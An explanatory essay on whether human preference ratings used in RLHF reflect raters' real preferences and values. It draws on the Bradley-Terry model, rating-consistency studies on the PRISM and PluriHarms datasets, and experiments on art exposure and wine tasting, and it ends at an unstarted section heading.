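# Can human preference ratings stand in for the values of the people who give them?

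## What a rating is and what it is taken to stand for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially chatbots, on people's judgements of what the systems produce. A company pays people to compare or score outputs, or collects such judgements from its users, and then trains the system towards the outputs those people favour. A rater is anyone who compares or scores outputs, and a rating is the response the company records, either a score on a scale or a choice between two items. Developers adopted the method because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. They treat a rating as a sign of what the rater values, and often as a sign of what is good. Philosophers debated similar assumptions long before computers existed, mostly about art and pleasure, and psychologists have since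 tested parts of this one.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes asking two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish in February 2025. One poem is in regular rhymed couplets, about a fish who finds her bowl as wide as the world. The other rhymes loosely and jokes that a goldfish's three-second memory makes every lap of the bowl feel new. Suppose a rater who seldom reads poetry sees the two side by side and clicks on the couplets. She may like rhyme, or she may have missed the joke and taken the looser lines for mistakes. She may also have had forty more pairs to get through and clicked on the poem on the left. In each case, the company records only that she chose the first poem over the second. Someone could check her answer to a factual question, such as who is president of the United States, but for the poems there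 is only her choice to go on.

### From clicks to a trained system

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps: people compare outputs, the developer combines their judgements, a reward model learns from the combined judgements, and the developer trains the system on the reward model's scores.

Developers collect comparisons in many ways. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and had them rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Other developers show two answers at a time, with or without an option for a tie, or ask for a thumbs up or down on a single answer. Some have raters mark how much better the preferred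 answer is on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training. A preference shows only that the rater judged one answer better than the alternatives shown. If both answers in a pair are wrong, one of them will still go into the data as the chosen answer.

A developer may combine the judgements by taking a majority vote on each pair, which is how *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) defines the data. The record is then the same for a vote of seven to three as for a vote of ten to none. The developer can also keep every choice as a separate entry, usually without the rater's name.

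The reward model is a second model that learns from the ratings to predict how highly people would rate a new output. Developers need it because training runs through far more outputs than people could read. It takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that this number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the influence of the screen layout on the rater.

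In the last step, the system produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score when the system drifted too far from its starting point. Raters don't need to look at any of these answers, because the reward model scores them using what it learned from the raters' earlier clicks.

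Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used alternative, skips the separate reward model. The developer adjusts the language model itself so that it gives more probability to the chosen answer in each pair and less to the rejected one, relative to the model before this training. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that answers still have an implicit score, or reward, and that the more the training has raised an answer's probability, the higher its reward. DPO uses the same clicks as data, so it raises the same question about what they mean, and for that reason Coyne extends almost all of his analysis to it. Developers now also let AI models make some of the comparisons. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest systems.

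### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices and the reward model supplies scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score, *s*, and makes the probability that a rater chooses X over Y depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_X - s_Y)}}$$

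The right-hand side is the logistic function. When the scores are equal, it gives a probability of one half. As X's lead grows, the probability approaches one but never reaches it, which allows for mistakes and changes of mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the model is appealing because it allows for noise, since real comparisons never follow a single set of scores exactly.

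In training, the developer runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. Suppose raters choose X over Y in 70% of comparisons. Solving for the gap gives

$$s_X - s_Y = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The fitting procedure finds the same figure by trial and error. For each recorded choice, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave that choice. If *p* is the predicted probability of X, seven choices for X and three for Y give a total penalty of −7 ln *p* − 3 ln(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.7. The total does not depend on who made which choice.

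So very different groups of people can produce the same 0.85. In one group, every rater picks X seven times in ten. In another, seven raters in ten always pick X and the other three always pick Y. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous choices between two items reveal the overall split and nothing more about the disagreement behind it. Their model also allows for raters who have no preference but must choose because the screen has no tie button. If four raters in ten always pick X and the other six pick X or Y with equal probability, X again gets 70% of the choices.

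| The group | Choices for X | Score gap | Chance that a rater, asked twice, gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater picks X seven times in ten | 70% | 0.85 | 42% |
| Seven in ten always pick X, three in ten always pick Y | 70% | 0.85 | 0% |
| Four in ten always pick X, six in ten have no preference and guess | 70% | 0.85 | 30% |

The last column shows how a developer could tell the groups apart, assuming that raters do not simply remember their first answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking the same rater a question again measures how much of the disagreement is stable, and that offering a "no preference" button measures how many raters have none. A developer who has only anonymous ratings can measure neither. This matters because more data would help with wavering raters, while a lasting split raises the questions of whose side the system should take and how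 a single score affects the minority.

The scores also have no natural zero point. Adding ten to both leaves every prediction the same, so a gap of 0.85 may separate two good poems or two bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the answers their contractors wrote averaged zero. The gap also doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers X. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the reason explicit by adding a noise term to the formula. If the difference in liking and the noise both double, the choices come out in the same proportions. A reader with a mild but steady preference and a distracted reader with a strong one can both choose X 70% of the time.

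Some patterns of choice do not fit any set of scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A because a different feature decides each comparison. A reader might choose one poem over a second for its rhyme, the second over a third for its joke, and the third over the first because it is shorter. No three scores can match these choices, because the first poem would have to score higher than itself. A reward model will still give each poem a score, fitting the choices as closely as it can.

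### Four claims that a rating may have to support

We need to define four words before we can use the click on the goldfish poem. A *preference* is a person's favouring of one thing over another, whether or not a rating records it. A *value* is what a person holds to be worth wanting or respecting and would use to criticise their own preferences. For example, someone who prefers gossip to news may think less of herself for it. (In reinforcement learning, "value" means an estimate of future reward, and Lambert complains that papers on RLHF do not always distinguish the two senses.) *Goodness* is how good a thing is by some standard, which can differ from how much a given person likes it. *Taste* is a person's disposition to like some things and not others. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume also used the word for a trained ability to notice what is good or bad in a work.

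With these in hand, the click might support any of four claims:

1. The rater holds this preference.
2. The preference reflects the rater's values.
3. The item is good.
4. A system should act on the rating.

Developers sometimes make a more modest claim. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted InstructGPT to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and they expressly did not equate these preferences with human values. It is easy to move from this claim to the larger ones, but each step needs its own argument.

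A rater can click without holding any preference. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so someone who finds two responses equally good must still favor one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that RLHF assumes both that a preference exists and that the rating task captures it. Raters who contradict themselves give some reason to doubt these assumptions. Ratings can also depend on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluation. A conscientious rater comparing answers to a dangerous request could choose opposite answers under the two sets of instructions without changing their mind.

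Even a real preference may conflict with the rater's values. Suppose a developer mixes poems by people with poems by machines and hides the authors. A reader who thinks a poem should come out of somebody's life may sincerely prefer a machine's poem, then disown the choice on learning where it came from. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, tested how beliefs about authorship affect the ratings of readers who were not experts in poetry. According to a press release on Nature Asia, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Some believed that a person had written the poems, some believed that an AI had, and some knew nothing about the author. Those who believed in an AI author gave lower ratings on 13 characteristics than those who believed in a human one, regardless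 of who had written the poem. The ratings alone don't show whether this reflects a considered view about art or a prejudice against machines.

The same experiment bears on whether a well-liked item is good. Readers who knew nothing about the author rated the AI poems above poems by well-known poets. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier to follow, and that non-experts mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis discusses the same study in a paper titled *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis 2024). If that judgment is right, these readers could have preferred what they value in a poem, such as being able to understand it, and still have passed over the better work. Someone who believes that a poem is good because readers like it will reply that Davis is only reporting another taste. But that reply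 does not work for factual questions. A rater who values accuracy may pick the more confident of two answers about a drug dose. Her choice expresses her values as well as she can manage, but if the dose is wrong, the answer is bad, however many raters agree with her. Ouyang and colleagues evidently saw this difference, since they tested truthfulness separately from preference.

An item may be good even though a system should not supply it. A locksmith might prefer a frank, exact guide to opening a common front-door lock, value frankness in manuals, and be right that the guide is excellent. A chatbot may still do harm by giving the guide to any stranger who asks. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, accordingly treats the decision to follow or override people's preferences as a separate stage, after the developer has collected, modelled and combined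 them.

Conversely, a system can have reason to act on a rating even when the item is not good. If a man wants the sing-song goldfish poem for his daughter's birthday card, a chatbot has reason to give it to him, whatever Davis would think of the verse. Coyne describes a public version of this, in which raters who represent the wider population have some authority to decide how a system behaves. Their choices would then give the developer a reason to act even without being evidence that the chosen answer was better.

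## Whether a rating records a preference the rater holds

A developer who sees that a rater clicked on the goldfish poem first needs to know whether the rater preferred it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers have mostly skipped this question. Much recent research is about how to combine the ratings of people who disagree, for instance by majority vote or by training a separate reward model for each user. Both methods treat every rating as a preference. If some ratings express no preference, the majority vote still counts them, and the personal reward model learns preferences its user doesn't have. A better way of combining the ratings would not help, because those ratings contain no information about what the rater prefers.

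When one of two answers is clearly better, they expect most raters to have a stable preference and to report it. They doubt this holds for judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where a rater may not have thought about the question before being asked to rate the answers.

### Answers without a settled opinion

Survey researchers knew long before AI developers did that people sometimes answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier and later answers were so weakly related that many people might as well have answered at random. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the question is called a *non-attitude*. The psychologist Jon Krosnick later suggested that people give such answers because they want to be cooperative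 or don't want to look ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option sharply changes the spread of answers. Raters are under similar pressure to answer, since contractors are paid for answering.

Other people have a preference that changes with how someone asks about it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) found that people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. It matters for RLHF because some developers collect choices and others collect scores. A rater could pick the rhymed goldfish poem when she sees both, yet give the looser poem a higher score on a slider. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) found that wording has similar effects, which they called framing. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a treatment that people judge differently when told its survival rate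 is 90% than when told its mortality rate is 10%.

Slovic concluded in 1995 that people often form a preference only when asked, based on whatever the question makes salient. Such a *constructed preference* still carries some information. A reader who picks one of two poems for its rhyme on Monday and the other for its joke on Tuesday likes both rhyme and jokes. A developer would be wrong only to treat either choice as her settled preference.

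### Four kinds of rating, and a problem that consistency tests miss

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds and match each with a way of detecting it.

| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | How to detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Show the same item again later | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed during the asking | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the rating with caution |
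| Measurement artefact | A misread answer, a misunderstood scale, or a habit such as favouring whatever comes first | Change the order of the items and look for ratings that make no sense | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A taste or value that the rater brings to the task | Check that it survives all of these changes and fits the rater's related views and actions | Train on it |

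The tests all use the same calculation. A developer takes the *n* items that a rater has rated twice and works out the share on which the two ratings roughly agree:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_{i1}-r_{i2}|\le\tau\,\big]$$

Here $r_{i1}$ and $r_{i2}$ are the two ratings of item *i*. The bracket equals one if they are within $\tau$ points of each other and zero otherwise. Ghafouri and colleagues usually set $\tau$ to 15 on a 100-point scale. When raters choose between two answers, the two ratings must match exactly, and someone who guesses will score about one half.

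A low score indicates a problem but not its cause. A rater who gives an answer 87 and later 54 may have no view of it, or may have conflicting views of it. Ghafouri and colleagues decide between these explanations by asking whether the content gives anyone a reason to have a preference, which is a matter of judgement.

Consistent ratings can still misrepresent what raters prefer. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has dementia, and raters must choose the most helpful of three replies. One reply explains the disease, another offers comfort, and the last lists phone calls to make this week. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will choose the explanation. Others may take it to mean supportive or practical and choose accordingly. Each could make the same choice next month, even with the replies in a different order. Psychologists call it *measurement non-invariance* when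 the same question measures different things in different people. The raters might even agree that the woman needs comfort most, and differ only over what "helpful" means.

If raters disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, the developer could offer different users different behaviour, but if they disagree because they read a word in the question differently, the developer should rewrite the question. Interviews with raters would help to tell which is happening, as would a statistical comparison of groups to see whether people who answer alike on related questions still answer this one differently.

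In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, and rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point, but different people agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is one for perfect agreement and zero for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. People may have had different ideas of what it takes for two texts to mean the same thing, and having them repeat their ratings would not reveal that.

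### Similar prompts in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation and gave two answers at each turn. Kirk and colleagues concede that the slider adds some noise, because it demands more thought than a simple choice.

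In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The prompts were requests that a user might type, without answers. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

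Both figures overstate the problem. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and it isn't inconsistent to give different answers different scores. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, keeping the topic and raising the harm step by step, so similar prompts may well deserve different ratings. The 673 observations also come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven differ in harm. In one of these four, the first prompt is a question about how a named school records grades, and the second is about what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Raters gave them 28 and 51 on average, which seems right.

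An appendix gives a still higher figure for PRISM, with the median rater inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, even though only 20% of all pairs were inconsistent. The figures probably differ because the median comes from a far larger pool, listed in the same appendix as 43,933 similar pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. Four answers to one opening message make six pairs, so PRISM's conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs with the same prompt and different answers. If most of the pool consists of such pairs, the 56.4% mainly reflects that people liked some answers better than others.

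### Identical answers with different scores

For a stricter comparison, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed their search of PRISM to 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One participant typed "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

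They classified 25 of the 44 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting. Another 14 were constructed preferences. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as balanced or evasive. Four were artefacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that repeated the user's question. They attributed only one pair to a genuine but unsettled view.

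These percentages depend heavily on how Ghafouri and colleagues coded the pairs. They could think of no reason to prefer one ordinary greeting to another, so they counted all 18 pairs with greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes. But a person might find "How can I help you today?" friendly in one mood and canned in another. The 57% also doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, since the search kept only pairs that were already inconsistent.

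Some of the pairs may not involve any change over time. After the opening message, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same short text twice. One of the 44 pairs is a reply to a participant's thanks for investment advice, with scores of 100 and 50. The participant is unlikely to have received that reply word for word in two separate conversations, so the identical answers may have appeared together and the participant may have felt obliged to favour one. The 50-point gap would still not record a preference, but the cause would be the design of the task, and a developer could fix it by removing duplicates.

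For PluriHarms, the fairest test uses the three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. In 71% of the 281 observations on these pairs, the two ratings differed by 15 points or less, and in 17% they differed by more than 30.

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm rating of each version | Raters whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
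| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

One rater gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0, the score for asking about the weather.

The change in the average rating matters as much as the changes in individual ratings. On the app prompts, many people changed their rating a good deal, but about as much in one direction as the other, so the average moved by one point. A developer who pools enough ratings can tolerate such changes. On the reactor prompts, the average fell by 15 points, and adding more raters would not have removed that difference.

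It is less clear whether those 15 points are an error. The first reactor prompt speaks of raising reactivity rapidly and ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage. The second speaks of maximising power output, which is what a power station normally tries to do, although it also mentions suppressing the automatic shutdown. Some raters may have been judging the asker's intentions. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that others might disagree. They also ran their own survey, with only 15 participants, in which the average shifted by 18 points for two pairs of reworded harm prompts.

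### Do inconsistent raters change the harm labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the pooled result. For this they used a different measure, which needs no repeated items. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same rater's ratings}}$$

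A ratio well below one means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the theme, which is taken as a sign of stable preferences. A ratio near one means that the theme makes no difference to how widely the scores vary.

Raters with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the rest. If this difference holds, the inconsistency does not simply cancel out, because the less consistent raters are also more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and report that leaving out the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

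In the appendix, 17 of 150 verdicts flip when the panels contain only consistent raters, and 11 flip when they contain only inconsistent ones. The headline figure seems to add these two separate exercises together (28 of 150, or 18.7%), so leaving out the inconsistent raters would flip only about 11%. This filter is drastic, since "inconsistent" here means the more inconsistent half of the raters. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% in the middle of the harm range, where a small change in the panel can easily change the majority verdict.

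A more serious problem with the ratio is that it partly measures how far people judge by topic. Suppose one prompt asks how to buy a gun legally and another asks how to smuggle guns. A rater who gives them 5 and 95 has a high variance within the theme, while a rater who gives 90 to anything about guns has a low one and so counts as more consistent. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may just have read more carefully. The 13-point difference is a real pattern in the data, but it doesn't show that the permissive raters lacked preferences.

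Ghafouri and colleagues could not usefully predict a rater's ratio from age, education, politics or personality. The ratio varied more between themes than between raters. A developer who wants steadier ratings would therefore do better to look for the themes where ratings are unsteady than to look for bad raters.

### Noise, lapses and changed beliefs

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that a richer noise model than the Bradley-Terry formula could account for these problems. They are sympathetic to this reply and accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer may reasonably train on this as a weak preference. But they object that a noise model does not distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a systematic response to wording.

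In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. In a retest that October, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), with a move to "about the same" counted as a change. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the difference suggests that strength of preference is worth recording, and developers lose that information when they reduce graded ratings to wins and losses.

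To see what 68% could mean, leave ties aside. If everyone leans towards one answer and picks it 80% of the time, two choices will match with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

But suppose instead that 36% of the judgements are completely fixed and the other 64% are coin tosses. Then the choices match with probability

$$0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

In the first case everybody has a preference, and in the second most judgements are non-attitudes. Asking a third time would not help to tell the cases apart, because all three choices would match 52% of the time in both. The "no preference" button that Saravanan and colleagues analysed would help.

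Defenders of current practice can also point out that individual wavering averages out. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of where people prefer to see advertisements in chatbot answers, supports them. It split its ratings at random into halves, and the pooled preferences from the two halves correlated at about 0.97. Pooled ratings can therefore be highly reproducible, but a shared reaction to wording would be reproducible too. Two random halves of the PluriHarms raters would probably both have rated the first reactor prompt as more harmful.

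Inattention is a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues excluded the eight people who failed any of three attention checks. The rest gave an average rating of 92 to three plainly harmful prompts and 7 to three plainly harmless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people who were not paying attention would have done badly on these too. These results rule out general carelessness, but not occasional lapses. People can rate an obvious prompt at a glance, but the reactor prompts need close reading, and participants had 150 prompts to get through after answering 60 questions about themselves. A rating given during a lapse would also fail to record a preference, but the developer could keep the question and shorten the sessions.

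A rating can also change while the preference behind it stays the same, for example because the rater has learned something or now believes something different about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who trusts the car's driving may rate the short road higher, and one who doubts it may rate the long one higher, although both want to arrive quickly and safely. In an experiment, the paper's researchers changed people's stated preferences by priming their beliefs about what a system could do. A framing test would register this change as instability, and a developer who discarded the ratings as a result would lose information about what people want.

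Chatbots trained with RLHF work well in practice, which might suggest that the ratings are good enough. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the faults in the ratings may be harmless in ordinary use, or that training may learn the reliable patterns despite them. Developers also often judge the finished system by more human ratings, which could contain the same faults.

Showing raters some items twice is a cheap, basic check of their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 bill. They advise putting at least 20 other items between the two showings and giving each rater 15 to 20 repeats. They leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent ratings produces a better reward model. It could produce a worse one if some raters waver on hard cases because they have noticed what makes those cases hard.

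## How experience changes ratings

A rater can pass every consistency test and still rate differently once she has more experience. The rater who picked the rhymed goldfish poem might spend a year reading poetry, then notice the joke in the other poem and choose that one instead. Both choices would be sincere, and she could have repeated each reliably at the time, but a developer who recorded only the first would have a record of a preference she no longer holds.

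Experience might improve a person's ratings by helping her notice more. It might also just get her used to certain things, or teach her what the people around her admire. Experiments with paintings, wine, fiction and shopping advice help distinguish these possibilities.

### Paintings seen more than once

People often like a thing more after seeing it several times, even if they don't remember seeing it. Psychologists call this the *mere exposure effect*. James Cutting (2003) suspected that it helps keep famous paintings famous. He assembled 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, with the two in each pair matched for painter, style, subject and rough date. He and an assistant counted 4,232 reproductions of these pictures in 980 books from Cornell University's libraries. Students tended to prefer whichever picture of a pair appeared more often in the books, although in the first study they recognised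 fewer than 3% of the pictures.

Cutting did not believe that students preferred the more published paintings simply because publishers reproduce the better ones and students can see which are better, so he tested the effect of exposure. At the start of 21 lectures in a perception course, he showed the class a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the course, he showed the less published picture of each pair four times and the more published one once. He then showed 51 pairs side by side and asked the 116 students present which picture in each they liked better. They chose the more published picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% in an earlier class that had not seen the slides. The extra showings removed the preference for the more published pictures but did not produce a clear preference for the others.

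Cutting argues that the slides would not have swayed students who judged by quality alone. He accepts that quality could still play some part, but thinks familiarity is enough to explain both results. But all the pictures were by accomplished painters, so students who looked at a good but little-known painting four times may have found more in it, which would have shifted their choices in the same direction. Two seconds is a short time for that, but it is possible. Cutting also tested schoolchildren, whose preferences did not follow the number of appearances in books. They may have seen the famous pictures too rarely to become familiar with them, or they may not yet have been able to tell which were better.

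Bad paintings can separate the two explanations. Meskin, Phelan and colleagues tested whether students would come to like them too in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013). Their examples of bad art were paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one reviewer called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". Their examples of good art were little-known landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais, which roughly match Kinkade's in subject and colour.

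According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), a press release, 57 students saw paintings in class over seven weeks, including works by Kinkade and Millais. They saw some paintings more often than others, then rated all 60 images on a ten-point scale. A control group rated the paintings without having seen them in class, according to the University of Leeds release *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, said in the Leeds release that students came to like Millais more, but their ratings of Millais did not change significantly, so the increase could be due to chance.

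Students' liking for Kinkade's paintings fell with repeated viewing, but their liking for Millais's did not rise. This rules out the explanation that familiarity alone drove liking for these paintings, since both painters would then have gained. It only partly supports the idea that repeated looking reveals quality, which predicts a gain for Millais as well as a loss for Kinkade. The students seem to have found faults in Kinkade without finding merits in Millais. Aaron Meskin compared the Kinkades to a badly made ale, which can seem fine at the first sip and undrinkable a few drinks later.

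Boredom could produce a similar fall in ratings. Kinkade's pictures may become tedious sooner because their effects are obvious at once. That would not by itself show that they are bad, since a good joke also wears out quickly. The comparison also used only one bad painter and one good one, so any other difference between the two could be responsible. Psychologists already knew that repetition does less to increase liking for things people dislike from the start, although Meskin and colleagues argue that the Kinkades did not fall into that category.

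Meskin, Moore and colleagues have since suggested a rough test of quality, in which a painting is probably bad if people like it less after seeing it repeatedly. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, they describe considering another painter, Armen Eloyan, for a follow-up experiment. They dropped him after coming to like his paintings, reasoning that he could not be bad after all. A follow-up with paintings chosen this way could hardly refute the theory, because researchers who reclassify every bad painting that people come to like will never find that exposure makes people like bad art.

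For chatbots, familiarity and discernment could change ratings in opposite directions. A rater, who usually sees an answer once, may enjoy an opening line that praises her question, while a user who gets such a line every day grows sick of it. But a rater who reads chatbot prose for months may come to like its style because she is used to it. A developer could test which happens by asking the same people to rate the same style at the beginning and end of several weeks' use.

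### Trained and untrained wine tasters

Trained tasters have had instruction as well as repeated exposure. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) compared trained and untrained tasters at 17 blind tastings in the United States. The 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings to 523 wines costing between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. Neither the taster nor the person serving knew anything about a wine except its colour. Tasters rated each wine bad, okay, good or great (scored from 1 to 4) before discussing it with the group. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course.

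Goldstein and colleagues fitted a line for each group. They used the natural logarithm of the price *P* in dollars, so that doubling the price counts the same for a $5 wine as for a $50 one:

$$\text{untrained rating} = 2.337 - 0.048\,\ln P$$

$$\text{trained rating} = 1.889 + 0.090\,\ln P$$

Putting two prices into these formulas gives the following predictions.

| Tasters | Wine at $5 | Wine at $50 |
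|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.26 | 2.15 |
| Trained | 2.03 | 2.24 |

The two groups' ratings differ more for the cheap wine, which trained tasters rated lower, than for the expensive one, which they rated higher. The groups' rating lines cross at $25.70, and most of the wines cost between $6 and $15, so trained tasters rated the typical wine lower than the other group did.

These differences are small. If one wine costs ten times as much as another, the model predicts that untrained tasters will rate it about four points lower on a 100-point scale and trained tasters about seven points higher. Price and training together account for only about 0.5 per cent of the variation in ratings. The upward slope for trained tasters could also be due to chance (p = 0.095). The evidence that the two groups' slopes differ is stronger (p = 0.015), so trained tasters probably did not share untrained tasters'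 slight dislike of more expensive wine.

Price is a doubtful measure of quality. Goldstein and colleagues mention evidence that good reviews by the critic Robert Parker raise the price of Bordeaux. Tasters who learned about wine from critics may rate expensive wines higher partly because critics helped set the prices.

The tastings also don't show that training changed anyone's taste, because people who already enjoyed what experts admire may have been more likely to take a course. Goldstein and colleagues leave this question open. Researchers could settle it by testing the same people before and after a course, along with others who had signed up but not yet started.

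An experiment with beer suggests that knowing what is in a drink can change how it tastes. Goldstein and colleagues describe how Lee and others gave people beer with vinegar in it. Some learned about the vinegar before tasting, and others after tasting but before rating. Those who knew beforehand gave lower ratings. If people had merely disapproved of vinegar in beer, both groups should have rated it equally low.

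Noticing more and liking different things may also be separate effects of training. Goldstein and colleagues also describe two experiments by Roman Weil in which people got three glasses, two of them holding the same wine, and tried to pick the odd one out. One experiment compared a good vintage with a bad one, and the other a reserve bottling with a regular one. About 40% answered correctly, when guessing would give 33%. Only about half of those who answered correctly preferred the supposedly better wine.

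This might seem to show that people can notice the difference without sharing the experts' preference, but most of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. For the vintages, where 41% were right, the share *d* who could really tell the wines apart follows from

$$d + \frac{1-d}{3} = 0.41, \qquad d \approx 0.12$$

Only about 28% of the people who answered correctly had noticed anything; the rest had guessed. Even if everyone who noticed preferred the good vintage and the guessers split evenly, it would have won only 64% of the group's votes. The group's actual even split is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that noticing leads to the expert preference.

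Even professional judges are often inconsistent. Robert Hodgson, a winemaker, tested judges at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008 for *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008). Each panel tasted 30 wines, including three glasses poured from the same bottle. Only about one judge in ten scored all three glasses within the same medal category. Another tenth sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. In 2009 Hodgson compared 13 American competitions and found that 47% of the wines entered in more than three of them had won a gold medal, but 84% of those gold medalists had received no award in another competition.

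A developer who screened raters for consistency might reject many of these judges, although they know far more about wine than most volunteers. Training might still have improved their average score for a wine, even if individual scores remained unreliable.

### Writers and general readers

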